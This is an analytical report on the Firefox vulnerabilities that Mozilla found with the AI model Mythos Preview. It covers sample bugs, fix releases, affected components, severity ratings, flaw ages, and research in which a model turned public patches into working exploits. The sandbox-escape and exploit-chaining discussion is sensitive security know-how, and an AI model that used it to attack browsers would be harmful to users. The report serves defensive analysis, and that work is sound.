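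Mozilla already knew about this general danger. *Initial RemoteImageProtocolHandler work*, a change completed for Firefox 147, was meant to avoid decoding untrusted images in the parent process, particularly the small icons that websites supply. The solution was to decode such images in a sandboxed process and return safe versions. The wallpaper flaw shows that a rule like this is hard to apply everywhere, because developers first have to notice which images are untrusted.

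This bug is also an exception to the harness's bias towards bugs that are easy to verify. A harmless picture decodes normally, so AddressSanitizer would detect nothing, even though the picture has reached a process where it doesn't belong. To recognise the flaw, the model or an engineer had to work out where the image could have come from and whether the parent process should trust it. Mozilla described this kind of reasoning as difficult to automate. The bug shows that the harness's search was not limited to crashes, though one example is not enough to judge how well it finds such flaws.

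### DNS replies and isolated libraries

The DNS flaw was also in the parent process, but the hostile data would come from the network instead of a compromised content process. DNS translates website names into network addresses. A DNS server can also send an HTTPS record, which tells the browser how to connect to a site. This record may contain keys for Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which hides the site's name from anyone watching the connection.

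In a rare case, the code that parsed these records read past the end of the buffer, the block of memory that held the reply, apparently because it relied on the buffer containing more valid data than it did. This buffer over-read didn't change any memory, but it leaked part of the parent process's stack, where a program keeps temporary data for the functions it is running.

An over-read like this could help with another attack, though it would not give an attacker control of the browser on its own. Operating systems place programs' code and data at unpredictable addresses, a protection known as address space layout randomisation (ASLR). An exploit that has to guess an address will usually fail. Stack memory often contains addresses, so a leak can make a separate memory safety bug much easier to exploit.

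The remaining flaw was in RLBox. This is separate from the sandbox around a content process, as it isolates a single library from the rest of the process that uses it. Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing* lists six libraries that Firefox protects this way:

- Graphite, which draws text in complex scripts
- Ogg, which reads a format for audio and video files
- Hunspell, which checks spelling
- Expat, which parses XML documents
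- WOFF2, which unpacks fonts for web pages
- SoundTouch, which changes the speed and pitch of audio

People outside Mozilla wrote these libraries, and several of them process files from websites. Mozilla compiles each library to WebAssembly and then translates it back into C before building it into Firefox. The resulting code can access only its own area of memory, so a memory safety bug in the library should not be able to corrupt anything outside it.

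Firefox still needs results from the library, such as the text of a parsed document or the size of a font. Since an attacker might have taken over the library, Firefox has to check these results before using them. The flaw was a gap in these checks, which Firefox makes when it copies values out of the isolated area. With a second bug in one of the libraries, an attacker could have used this gap to break out of RLBox and affect the surrounding process. If that was a content process, the attacker would still be inside its sandbox.

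An older Mozilla report, *Access violation on nsExpatDriver::HandleError*, describes a simpler version of this problem. A developer found that Firefox used a column number from Expat as an array index without checking it first, but saw no obvious way to do more than crash the program. That bug was a single missing check in the code for one library, whereas the flaw in the May sample was in the checking logic itself and so may have affected more than one library.

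### Which releases fixed the twelve bugs?

The sample comes from several releases. Mozilla says it fixed the WebTransport flaw in Firefox 149 and ESR 140.9. Its *NaN-boxing type confusion in JSIPCValue deserialization* also lists Firefox 149 as the first fixed version and both support releases as unaffected. Mozilla's *Escape analysis bypass via phi* lists Firefox 150 and ESR 140.10 as the fixed versions for the WebAssembly flaw. The table shows the first non-ESR version of Firefox with each fix.

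| Bug | Component | Class | Fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024918 | WebAssembly compiler | Uninitialised memory | 150 |
| 2024437 | Legend element | Probably an object lifetime error | 149.0.2 |
| 2024653 | Object element | Use-after-free through re-entrancy | 150 |
| 2025977 | XSLT | Use-after-free through re-entrancy | 150 |
| 2027298 | Colour picker | Use-after-free through re-entrancy | 150 |
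| 2026305 | Table layout | Integer overflow | Probably 149.0.2 |
| 2021894 | IndexedDB | Use-after-free through a race condition | Probably 149 |
| 2022034 | JavaScript messages between processes | Type confusion | 149 |
| 2022733 | WebTransport | Use-after-free through a race condition | 149 |
| 2023817 | New-tab wallpaper | Misplaced trust in IPC data | Probably 149.0.2 |
| 2023958 | DNS parsing | Buffer over-read | Probably 149.0.2 |
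| 2029813 | RLBox | Incomplete checking of untrusted values | Probably 150.0.2 |

The five entries marked "probably" are inferences from the bug numbers and the number of samples in each release's rollups. Four of the twelve samples are in none of the April rollups. Two of these are the NaN and WebTransport flaws, and the other two are most likely the IndexedDB and RLBox flaws. The IndexedDB report has the lowest bug number in the sample, slightly below those of the two flaws fixed in Firefox 149. The RLBox report has the highest, so Mozilla probably received it too late to fix it in Firefox 149.0.2 on 7 April. If the RLBox fix is in none of the April rollups, it most likely came in Firefox 150.0.2, the latest release mentioned in Mozilla's 7 May post.

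That leaves the table, wallpaper and DNS flaws for Firefox 149.0.2. The wallpaper flaw's place in that release is the least certain, because it was not strictly a memory safety bug and might not have been included in a rollup for such bugs.

Opus 4.6 probably found the NaN and WebTransport flaws. Both are potential sandbox escapes, which Mozilla had begun searching for with Opus 4.6, and Mozilla fixed both in Firefox 149. That release is not among the four that Mozilla listed as containing fixes for bugs found by Mythos Preview, which are 149.0.2, 150, 150.0.1 and 150.0.2. However, Mozilla did not name the model behind any of the twelve reports, and the reporter fields in Bugzilla don't show it either. For instance, Holler's account filed the NaN report, and an account named bugmon filed the one on WebAssembly.

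Press coverage sometimes credited Mythos Preview with the whole sample. The trade publication PPC Land described nine of the twelve reports in a section on what the model had found in Firefox 150. Only two of those nine, the WebAssembly and XSLT flaws, are in that release's rollups, and Mozilla has not said that Mythos Preview found either.

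## Which parts of Firefox were affected?

Mozilla has not published a breakdown of the 271 vulnerabilities by component. Its May post divides them only by severity, and the twelve bug reports it made public are too few and too selectively chosen to show how many flaws each part of the browser had. Mozilla's advisory for the release, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150* (2026), lists the affected component for each individual CVE, but not for the three rollups that contain the bugs Mozilla found itself.

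The official records of the rollups are no more specific. CISA added the same three error types to Mozilla's *CVE-2026-6784* (2026) and to the CVE Program's records for CVE-2026-6785 and CVE-2026-6786: out-of-bounds reads, out-of-bounds writes and use-after-frees. These errors can occur almost anywhere in a large C++ program.

Still, public evidence shows which components contained six of the 316 bugs in those rollups. Four are in the twelve sample reports and affected XSLT, the object element, the colour picker and the WebAssembly compiler. Mozilla later moved the other two, one in WebRTC's networking code and one in audio and video playback, to their own CVEs. It has since cut the list for CVE-2026-6784 from 55 bugs to 53.

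The six bugs are about 2% of the total and not a random sample. Mozilla chose four as examples, and the other two probably became visible only because older versions of Firefox needed the fixes too. Mozilla came closest to describing a cluster in its May post, where it mentioned several sec-high problems in XSLT, but it didn't say how many there were or whether they were all in Firefox 150.

### Components in the outside reports

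The advisory gives more detail about the 38 flaws that people outside Mozilla reported. None of these is among the 271, but they are from the same release, and Mozilla assigned the component names itself.

The table groups them by the Firefox source code directory where each component mainly belongs. The directory descriptions largely follow Mozilla's *Firefox Source Code Directory Structure*. The last column counts entries that mention a use-after-free, uninitialised memory, an invalid pointer or incorrect boundary conditions. These entries are the most comparable to the bugs in the rollups, which Mozilla describes as memory safety bugs.

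| Directory | What it does | Outside reports | Memory errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| dom, media code | Plays audio and video, and handles video calls | 11 | 9 |
| dom, other code | Represents web pages, gives scripts access to browser features and stores websites' data | 7 | 2 |
| js | Runs JavaScript and WebAssembly | 4 | 3 |
| netwerk | Transfers data to and from servers, and manages cookies | 4 | 0 |
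| gfx | Draws text, images and shapes | 3 | 1 |
| security | Provides encryption and checks certificates | 3 | 2 |
| browser and toolkit | Provide the desktop interface and components shared between applications | 2 | 0 |
| widget | Connects Firefox to each operating system's windows and controls | 1 | 1 |
| uriloader | Finds a way to open content, including files Firefox can't display | 1 | 0 |
| devtools | Provides tools for web developers | 1 | 0 |
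| mobile | Contains Firefox for Android | 1 | 0 |
| layout | Arranges the contents of a page on the screen | 0 | 0 |
| accessible | Supports screen readers and other assistive software | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 38 | 18 |

The assignment to directories is approximate, since a fix can be outside a component's main directory. For example, much of WebRTC's code is an outside library in another directory, third_party.

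Media code accounts for 11 of the 38 reports and half of the memory errors. Both of the bugs that Mozilla moved out of its rollup were also in media code, so Mozilla's own staff found flaws there too. But two bugs are too few to tell whether media code had a similar share of the other 314.

In at least two areas, networking and layout, the outside reports are a poor guide to what Mozilla's own search could find. None of the four networking entries describes a memory error, but Mozilla's sample includes a buffer over-read in the code that parses DNS replies. No outside report in Firefox 150 was about layout, but the sample includes an overflow in the layout of HTML tables. Mozilla probably fixed both flaws in 149.0.2, so they wouldn't be among the 271. They still show that these areas had memory safety bugs that outside reporters could have missed.

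### What the affected areas have in common

*SoK* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of earlier browser flaws, helps explain why some areas come up repeatedly. It classifies 2,233 reports of memory corruption in Chrome and Firefox, published from 2016 to 2025, by the type of input an attacker controls, the component that processes it and that component's privileges. It also compares the results with how much of the code existing fuzzers reach.

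The study found five areas with many bugs and too little testing:

- the code that connects web page scripts to browser features
- the boundary around PDFium, Chrome's PDF reader
- the graphics code behind WebGL, which lets web pages draw 3D images
- the code that handles clicks, typing and other user input
- the code that receives messages from other processes

The PDFium problem does not apply to Firefox, which displays PDFs with a JavaScript program. Six of Mozilla's twelve samples fall into three of the other areas. The object element flaw was in code that runs when a script changes an attribute, and the colour picker flaw depended on a user's choice. The IndexedDB, WebTransport, NaN and wallpaper flaws involved data that a compromised content process could send to the parent process.

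The match is suggestive, but Mozilla chose the samples and may have favoured bugs that are hard to find by fuzzing. The study also combined data from two browsers, so its pattern may not hold for Firefox alone.

In each of these areas, code has to rely on assumptions about something it doesn't fully control. In the dom directory, the assumption is often about how long an object will last, as in the re-entrancy bugs among the samples. Scripts can interfere in many places there because dom contains a large share of the features they can use.

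With media, the problem is more often the data itself. Audio and video files are binary formats containing lengths and positions that an attacker can set to any value. A program that uses a false length without checking it may read or write past the end of a buffer. Five of the nine memory errors that outsiders reported in media code were incorrect boundary conditions, which fits this pattern. Zheng and colleagues put Chrome's media code at roughly 4 million lines, most of it in third-party libraries.

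Graphics code has both problems and often passes data between processes. When a page uses WebGL or its newer counterpart, WebGPU, its script runs in a content process, but a separate graphics process does much of the work. The page can also supply shaders, which are small programs that Firefox must translate before the graphics card can run them. An attacker can therefore use an ordinary web page to reach the graphics process without first taking over a content process.

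The process that code runs in can matter as much as the directory it is in. According to Zheng and colleagues, Firefox decodes video in a process with very few privileges, but its graphics process is sandboxed only on Windows. They also note that Firefox checks website certificates in the parent process, even though an attacker's server can supply the certificate.

Their account seems too simple in placing the rest of Firefox's networking code in a separate process with moderate privileges, because the DNS flaw leaked memory from the parent process. The directory alone would also be misleading for the WebRTC bug that Mozilla moved to its own CVE. Mozilla described it as a sandbox escape, which most media flaws are not.

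### Counting the internal finds by directory

Firefox's public source code history makes it possible to match many more of the 316 bugs to parts of the browser. Developers record each fix as a commit, which shows the files they edited and normally includes the bug number. An independent inventory on the website xark.es collects the commits tied to Firefox 150's CVEs and covers 292 of the 316 bugs in the rollups. The table above includes none of those bugs, so it can't replace a count based on the inventory.

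The 24 missing bugs are spread over all three rollups:

| Rollup CVE | Bugs in the original list | Missing from the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6784 | 55 | 6 |
| CVE-2026-6785 | 154 | 13 |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 | 5 |
| Total | 316 | 24 |

A count based on the inventory should use distinct bug numbers, because one bug can need several commits. Bugs that touch more than one directory are harder to count. The colour picker, for instance, involves both a form field in dom and a native window in widget. If such a bug is counted once in each directory, the directory totals will add up to more than the number of bugs. If it is counted only once, someone has to decide which directory the mistake began in. The edited files don't always show that, because developers may have added a check in one component for a mistake that began in another.

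Directories are also much coarser than the components in Mozilla's advisories. The dom directory includes web page elements, databases and video playback, which are largely unrelated. Some directory names are also misleading. Mozilla describes third_party as the place for code maintained outside the organisation, but keeps its copy of the XML parser Expat under parser and some media libraries under media. A count for third_party would leave out some of the outside code in Firefox.

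A more basic limit is that the inventory doesn't distinguish the 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview from the 45 that Mozilla found in other ways. Suppose it listed 50 bugs in a directory, none of which also belonged to another directory. If all 45 of the other bugs were among them, only five would have come from Mythos Preview. If none were, and all 24 missing bugs belonged there too, as many as 74 could have come from Mythos Preview. Such extremes are unlikely, but for any directory with 45 bugs or fewer, it would be impossible to tell from the inventory alone whether the model had found any of them.

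### Bug counts and search effort

Mozilla chose which files and functions to scan, so even a complete list of the 271 vulnerabilities by component would not show which part of Firefox is least safe. Its first experiments looked only for sandbox escapes, which would tend to produce more findings in code that handles messages between processes, whether or not that code had more flaws than other code. Mozilla's post did not list the files it scanned or the time it spent on each.

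The same problem is easier to see in the outside reports. Two people reported all five WebRTC flaws in Mozilla's advisory. Two of the four entries for the JavaScript and WebAssembly engine came from Anthropic's team, which had chosen to start its search in the JavaScript engine. If these people had looked elsewhere, the table would have been quite different.

The amount of code in each component matters too. Zheng and colleagues estimate that Chrome's graphics component has about 33 million lines, its HTML engine about 10 million and its JavaScript engine about 3 million. Firefox's figures will differ, but its components also vary greatly in size, so a large one could have more bugs than a small one and still have fewer per line. A fair comparison would have to account for both each component's size and how thoroughly Mozilla had searched it.

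A high count can be a good sign for a component, because Mozilla has fixed these flaws. A component with no entries may be well written, or nobody may have searched it carefully.

Braun and Kerschbaumer reported that Mozilla has stopped using rollups for vulnerabilities it finds internally. If the separate advisories for later releases name components, as the individual entries for Firefox 150 do, readers will be able to count these vulnerabilities by component without reconstructing the list from commits.

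## How severe were the flaws?

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities (66%) sec-high, 80 (30%) sec-moderate and 11 (4%) sec-low, according to its May post. The table compares these ratings with those of the 38 flaws that outsiders reported in the same release. The figures for those 38 flaws come from the impact labels in Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 150, which presumably follow the same internal ratings.

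| Rating | Meaning | Found with Mythos Preview | Reported by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| sec-high | An attacker can trigger the flaw during normal use, for example when someone visits a web page | 180 (66%) | 9 (24%) |
| sec-moderate | The flaw would be sec-high, but the victim has to take unusual and complex steps | 80 (30%) | 18 (47%) |
| sec-low | The flaw is annoying but far from harmful, such as a safe crash | 11 (4%) | 11 (29%) |
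| Total | | 271 | 38 |

Mozilla makes no technical distinction between sec-high and the rating above it, sec-critical, which it reserves for flaws that are already public or that it knows attackers are using. The absence of sec-critical ratings among the 271 isn't very reassuring, because Mozilla found these bugs itself and kept them private. Even the worst of them would have been rated sec-high unless someone else had found it first.

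The bugs the model found were rated more severe on average than those reported by outsiders, partly because the outside reports include spoofing, cookie problems and other flaws that don't corrupt memory. Of the 18 outside reports of memory errors, eight were rated high, six moderate and four low. That is still a smaller share of high ratings than among the 271, but with only 18 reports the difference may be partly chance.

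### Crash symptoms instead of exploits

Mozilla usually rates a memory safety bug by what AddressSanitizer reports when the bug occurs. Developers build this tool into a test version of Firefox, where it tracks which memory the program is allowed to use and checks reads and writes against that record. When Firefox uses memory it has already released, or goes past the end of a block, the tool stops the program and reports the type of error and where it happened. An ordinary copy of Firefox might keep running after the same error with no visible problem.

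Mozilla's engineers treat a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access as a predictable symptom of a sec-high bug. They generally don't build an exploit, which is a working attack that uses the bug. They assume that someone could build one with enough effort.

An exploit takes much more than the original error. The attacker must influence what the misused memory contains, often learn where other things are in memory, and make all of this work reliably on other people's computers. Some bugs can't be exploited, but showing this can take an expert a long time, and the expert may be wrong.

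Mozilla says skipping this step reduces the risk of dismissing a bug that turns out to be dangerous and leaves engineers more time to find and fix other bugs. As a result, the 180 sec-high bugs include an unknown number that no attacker could ever have used. This approach makes sense for Mozilla because it would want to fix most of these bugs anyway, but it makes it harder to work out how much danger Firefox's users were in.

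Mozilla's severity rating is not fully automatic. Two of the three flaws that Anthropic's team reported separately were an invalid pointer and a use-after-free, and Mozilla rated both moderate. Presumably it considers how a victim would encounter a bug as well as what the tool reports.

Still, the 66% is partly a result of how Mozilla searched. The harness relies on AddressSanitizer to confirm memory errors, and these errors are the main reason to rate a bug sec-high, so the search would produce many sec-high bugs even if few were exploitable.

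Anthropic has some evidence on how often Firefox bugs are exploitable, though not for the 271. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly a model could turn a public patch into a working exploit. It studied N-days, which are vulnerabilities that are already public but that some users haven't patched. The researchers used Firefox and Windows flaws disclosed in January and February, after the models' knowledge cutoff dates, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

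OffSeq's *N-Days to N-Hours*, a summary of the research, reports that Mythos Preview produced eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches. If each exploit used a different flaw, the model succeeded with 44% of the patches.

That percentage isn't a reliable estimate for the 180 sec-high bugs, because the researchers may have chosen promising flaws and a skilled person might succeed where the model failed. An exploit for one flaw may also have left the attacker still confined to the sandbox. But the result makes it unlikely that almost all of Mozilla's sec-high bugs were harmless.

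### What an attacker can do with one flaw

Most of the 180 sec-high bugs would have been useful only as one part of a longer attack. For example, an attacker who exploited a bug in Firefox's JavaScript compiler would control only the content process for one site. Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Hardening* explains that the sandbox is meant to keep such an attacker from compromising the operating system. To take over the computer, the attacker would also need a sandbox escape and perhaps an information leak.

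At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2025, two groups of researchers demonstrated working exploits against Firefox's content process, but neither escaped the sandbox. Mozilla's *Firefox Security Response to pwn2own 2025* (2025) attributes this to recent changes in the sandbox's architecture, based on what it calls verbal confirmation. Mozilla still released fixed versions on the day of the second exploit. Competitors escaped the sandbox in earlier years, so it makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

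Another defence, freezing JavaScript's template objects (prototypes), blocked the model's attempts at one kind of sandbox escape. NVD's *CVE-2022-1529 Detail* describes an earlier flaw of the kind this defence was meant to stop. The parent process used the contents of a message to look up parts of a JavaScript object, so an attacker could send a message that tampered with a prototype other code relied on, and could then run their own JavaScript in the parent process.

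Mozilla began to block this whole approach in 2022. Mozilla's *Try to automatically seal Object/Array/Function constructors/prototypes in the shared system global* describes a simple first version of the defence, which covered three basic types of object and could be extended to others later. It was ready for Firefox 103, but Mozilla also added it to Firefox 102 and the support release of the time.

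Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Help Net Security that Mozilla's layered defences had led to Mythos "repeatedly failing to exploit vulnerabilities". That is a little broader than Mozilla's report that one type of sandbox escape had failed. Other types succeeded in Mozilla's tests, including the IndexedDB and NaN flaws among the twelve sample reports.

Because attackers have to combine flaws, some fixes matter much more than others. If an attacker knows ten ways to take over a content process and two ways to escape the sandbox, and any of the ten works with either of the two, there are 20 possible attacks. Fixing one content-process bug removes two, while fixing one sandbox escape removes ten. Mozilla hasn't said how many of the 271 were sandbox escapes. That number would be more useful for judging the effect on attackers than the split between sec-high and sec-moderate.

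### The "critical" rollup and evidence of attacks

The advisories are little help in checking the ratings, because each rollup CVE has a single rating for all its bugs. All three rollups in Firefox 150 are rated high. If they contain all of the 271, at least 91 of their 316 bugs had a lower rating. One example became visible when Mozilla later gave two bugs from CVE-2026-6784 their own entries. It rated the error in audio and video playback high, like the rollup, but the sandbox escape in WebRTC only moderate.

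A week after Firefox 150, Mozilla released Firefox 150.0.1 and rated a rollup of 19 bugs fixed in it, CVE-2026-7322, critical. By Mozilla's definition, this rating should mean that at least one of the bugs was public or under attack. However, Mozilla's advisory has only the standard text about memory safety bugs, and it rates the release as a whole high. The May post, published nine days later, explains what sec-critical means and mentions Firefox 150.0.1, but doesn't mention the rollup's critical rating.

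Mozilla gave more detail in July. Its advisory for Firefox 152.0.6 (Mozilla, 2026) lists two critical flaws and is rated critical overall. Mozilla wrote that exploit code for each flaw was public but that it knew of no attacks.

There are several possible explanations for the label on CVE-2026-7322. One of the 19 bugs may have been in an outside library whose developers had already published a fix, which would have made the flaw public. Someone may also have disclosed a bug in another way. The label may simply be a mistake, which would explain why it doesn't match the rating of the whole release. It seems less likely that Mozilla knew about an attack and didn't mention it, given how it handled the July flaws.

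Evidence from CISA also suggests there was no attack. GCVE (2026) reproduces the agency's 30 April assessment, which lists exploitation as "none", meaning that CISA knew of no attacks or public exploit code. But CISA relies largely on reports from others, so it could have missed something that Mozilla knew.

The bugs in CVE-2026-7322 are not among the 271, which Mozilla fixed a week earlier. Some may still have been found with Mythos Preview, since Mozilla says Firefox 150.0.1 fixed more bugs found with the model.

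No public report links any of the 271 vulnerabilities to a real attack. Mozilla rated none of them sec-critical, the rating it must give a bug that it knows attackers are using, which suggests that Mozilla knew of no attacks. But a careful attacker leaves little evidence. Even if investigators found an attack on an old version of Firefox, they would have to match it to one of hundreds of bugs whose reports are mostly private.

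There is no evidence that attackers were already using the 271 flaws, though some of the coverage may have given that impression by calling them zero-days. Many people associate the word with flaws under attack, but Xiao and colleagues use it for vulnerabilities that a program's maintainers don't know about, which fits the 271 before Mozilla found them.

### Were the fixes mostly hardening?

In April, before Mozilla had published any ratings, the website xark.es questioned the significance of the announcement. It argued that many of the fixes looked like hardening, which makes code more robust without necessarily fixing a vulnerability. It also pointed out that nobody had shown the bugs to be exploitable, and that a raw count is a poor measure of what attackers had lost.

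SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* gave a similar assessment based on the advisory. It said many of the 271 were probably less severe or didn't qualify for a public CVE, since only three CVEs were credited to Claude. It suggested they might include hardening and bugs in code that attackers couldn't exploit.

Mozilla's May figures count strongly against this reading, though it was reasonable in April. Mozilla rated only 11 of the bugs sec-low and gave two-thirds the highest rating available to a private bug. The harness also had to produce a test case that triggered each suspected fault, so its findings were more than code that looked risky.

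A fix for a real vulnerability can look like hardening. A use-after-free may be fixed by one line that keeps an object in memory longer, or by a check that the object still exists. Developers add similar lines as a precaution, so someone who can see the change but not the bug report or the test often can't tell whether it fixes a real vulnerability.

The objection about exploitability still stands, because a reproducible test shows that a bug is real but not that an attacker could use it. Mozilla acknowledges in its May post that a sec-high or sec-critical bug is not necessarily a practical exploit. Most of the tests are still private, so outsiders can't try to build exploits for a sample of the 271 and see how many work.

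This uncertainty matters less for comparisons over time. If Mozilla counted doubtful bugs as vulnerabilities in 2026, it presumably did the same in 2025, so the earlier totals also include bugs that nobody could have exploited. The rise in fixes is real even if some of the fixed bugs were not strictly vulnerabilities. The main risk to the comparison is that the harness may find unexploitable bugs more often than people do, and Mozilla has no figures on that.

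How much attackers lost is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many bugs were left. Suppose Firefox had 2,000 sec-high bugs before the release and an attacker had a working exploit that relied on two of them, chosen at random. Fixing 180 would remove 9% of the bugs and have a 17% chance of breaking the exploit. If there were only 400 such bugs, fixing 180 would remove 45% of them and have a 70% chance of breaking the exploit.

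Nobody knows the real number, and the bugs that attackers use aren't a random sample. Attackers lost more than this calculation suggests if models and people tend to find the same bugs, and less if attackers favour flaws that Mozilla's harness is bad at verifying. The count of 271 therefore supports the claim that Firefox became safer, but it doesn't measure how much safer.

### Did the model match elite researchers?

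In Mozilla's April post, Holley called Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. He based this on Mozilla's many years of studying those researchers' work. Few organisations have more of that experience, but his claim is still a judgement. Mozilla didn't test the researchers and the model on the same code for the same amount of time.

The sample reports support part of the claim. Several describe bugs that depend on the timing of separate processes or on interactions between distant parts of the browser, and fuzzers had missed some of them for years. People who find bugs like these are usually very good at reading code. However, Mozilla hasn't said which samples came from Mythos Preview and which from weaker models.

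Much less evidence supports Holley's broader statement that Mozilla had found no category of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't. According to *Security/Firefox/Security Bug Life Cycle/Security Advisories*, Mozilla's guide for advisory writers, internally found flaws usually get their own entry unless they are simple memory corruption. In Firefox 150, the original individual entries all appear to be outside reports, and the internal finds are all in rollups of memory safety bugs. If Mozilla followed its guide, the model's finds in that release were almost all of one broad type.

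By contrast, 20 of the 38 outside reports in Firefox 150 didn't describe a memory error. They included ways to bypass protections, spoof parts of the browser and gain extra privileges. The public record for Firefox 150 is therefore not enough to establish that Mythos Preview matches people in every category. The model may still be able to find such flaws, as Mozilla's harness was best at confirming memory corruption and may not have searched thoroughly for anything else.

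Holley also wrote that an elite researcher could have found every bug the model found. This is hard to test because a bug often looks obvious once explained, so engineers who read a finished report with a working test case may overestimate the chance that a person would have found the bug unaided.

Holley expected this to remain true because Firefox is modular and its developers designed it so that people can reason about whether it is correct, so its bugs should be within human understanding. He added in a footnote that this could change if AI writes more of the code and programs become too complex for people to follow. He considered it essential to prevent that in browsers and operating systems.

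### Are the defects finite?

Each version of Firefox has a finite number of bugs, but developers keep adding new ones, so progress depends on Mozilla finding bugs faster than developers add them. The WebAssembly flaw in the sample came from a change made for Firefox 137, and the NaN flaw came from work meant to make Firefox safer. Mozilla's plan to scan new patches as they arrive addresses this problem, and is probably more important to Holley's prediction than the 271 fixes.

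It is also hard to know when the search is finished. Mozilla had already found many bugs with Opus 4.6 when Mythos Preview found hundreds more. A scan that finds nothing new may therefore mean that no bugs remain, or only that the current model can't find the ones that do.

One way to estimate how many bugs remain is to see how often separate searches find the same ones. The more often outsiders report bugs that Mozilla already knows about, the fewer are probably left of the kind that both can find. Mozilla removes duplicates from its findings, so it should have some of this information, but neither of its posts on the 271 vulnerabilities gives the figures.

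Mozilla was still fixing many flaws five months later. *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (Antipov, 2026) reports 76 vulnerabilities in a Firefox release at the end of September. *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports a total of more than 100 for that week's Chrome and Firefox updates. Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote in November that many recent releases had included more security fixes.

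Seventy-six is far below the 354 bugs in Firefox 150, but more than three times the average for a whole month in 2025. It is too early to call this a decline from a peak, because Mozilla changed how it lists internal finds sometime between July and November, and it moved to a faster release cycle in September, so each release now covers less time. The September figure also doesn't separate new bugs from old ones that earlier scans had missed. Holley's prediction would be much better supported if Mozilla could show that repeated scans of the same old code, with better models each time, found fewer and fewer bugs.

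Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Holley that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly. The N-day experiments show why speed matters. A published patch can make a bug more dangerous for people who haven't updated Firefox, because it helps attackers find the flaw.

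## How old were the flaws, and why were they missed?

Mozilla gave exact ages for only two of the flaws it described in May. The one in XSLT was 20 years old, and the one in the legend element was 15. Mozilla chose these two among its twelve examples, so they don't show how old the flaws typically were. The legend flaw probably isn't one of the 271, since the CVE Program's record for CVE-2026-5731 lists its fix under Firefox 149.0.2, but only Mozilla could confirm that.

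Mozilla's *use PLDHash for keys*, a Bugzilla entry from about 2003, describes a change to the index involved in the XSLT flaw. Firefox had been searching three levels of hash tables for each key, and a developer merged them into one to save time. The flaw depends on how such a table moves its entries when it grows, so this change could have introduced it, though Mozilla hasn't confirmed that. If the change did introduce the flaw, the flaw would be closer to 23 years old than 20.

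### Estimating ages from the support releases

For most of the other flaws, the advisories imply a minimum age. Mozilla starts each Extended Support Release (ESR) from a copy of the current Firefox code and then adds little except fixes, so a bug in one of these branches is most likely at least as old as the branch. Mozilla released ESR 115 in July 2023 and ESR 140 in June 2025.

Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox ESR 115.35* (2026) includes only one of the three rollups from Firefox 150, CVE-2026-6785. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox ESR 140.10* (2026) includes CVE-2026-6785 and CVE-2026-6786. Neither advisory includes the third rollup, CVE-2026-6784.

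| Rollup CVE | Bugs | Oldest branch listed | Bugs probably date from | Minimum age in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6785 | 154 | ESR 115 | July 2023 or earlier | 2 years 9 months |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 | ESR 140 | June 2025 or earlier | 10 months |
| CVE-2026-6784 | 55 | Firefox 149 | Unknown | No useful minimum |

The counts come from the bug lists in the CVE records, such as the CVE Program's record for CVE-2026-6785 and GCVE's copy of the one for CVE-2026-6786. Mozilla's May post swaps the figures, which would mean that only 55 of the 316 bugs date from July 2023 or earlier, instead of 154.

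The 316 bugs include 45 that Mozilla found without Mythos Preview. Even if all 45 were in CVE-2026-6785, the other 109 bugs in that rollup would be among the 271. So at least 40% of the 271 had probably been in Firefox for almost three years. By the same reasoning, at least 216 of them, or about 80%, had been there since June 2025 or earlier. Mozilla could not have found these bugs by scanning only new changes to the code, so it was right to start with existing files.

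### How reliable are these dates?

Some of the 154 bugs may be younger than the ESR 115 branch. Mozilla had updated the branch for almost three years by April, and any fix it copied there could have introduced a bug. This probably applies to only a few of the 154, since the copied fixes make up a small part of the code.

The opposite error is likely to be more common. A support release may contain a bug that its advisory doesn't mention, because Mozilla doesn't copy every fix to every branch. Mozilla's bug report *use-after-poison in BuildTextRuns* shows that Mozilla fixed an older memory error in Firefox 119 and ESR 115 but marked it "wontfix" for ESR 78, ESR 91 and ESR 102. This label usually means Mozilla has decided to leave the bug in that version.

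The 38 outside reports in Firefox 150 suggest that Mozilla often leaves less serious flaws unfixed in its support releases. The advisory for ESR 140.10 includes all nine of the reports rated high, 13 of the 18 rated moderate and only one of the 11 rated low. Mozilla probably didn't think most of the minor flaws were worth fixing in the older branch, though they might instead be newer on average and so less likely to exist there.

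Mozilla moved two bugs out of CVE-2026-6784, on 29 April and 7 May. Both were probably in Firefox by June 2025 too, because they are among the fixes for ESR 140.10.1, although the advisory for ESR 140.10 did not list them.

Other bugs in the same rollup may be much older. The lowest bug number in the rollup is below that of the BuildTextRuns report, which dates from early 2020. Two more are below the number of a change that may have fixed the BuildTextRuns error in Firefox 119, released in October 2023. If these three reports were always about the same faults, the bugs were in Firefox long before ESR 140, and they weren't missed in the ordinary sense, because someone had reported them years before Mozilla fixed them.

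The estimates in the table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. In the table, 49% of the 316 bugs date from July 2023 or earlier. If five of the other 162 were also that old, more than half of the bugs would have been in Firefox for almost three years or longer.

Mozilla could probably give much better dates. When developers ask permission to add a security fix, they state on a form which branches have the flaw and, if some don't, which change introduced it. Mozilla has published one of these forms, for an unrelated use-after-free, CVE-2026-24869. The developer wrote that the flaw affected only Firefox 147 and newer. Similar answers for the 271 would show how many were recent mistakes, but most of those reports are still private.

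### The ages of the sample bugs

The same method works for ten of the twelve sample bugs, and for a few of them its results can be compared with other evidence.

| Flaw | Oldest branch known to be affected | Other evidence of age |
|---|---|---|
| XSLT | ESR 115 | 20 years old, according to Mozilla |
| Legend element | ESR 115 | 15 years old, according to Mozilla |
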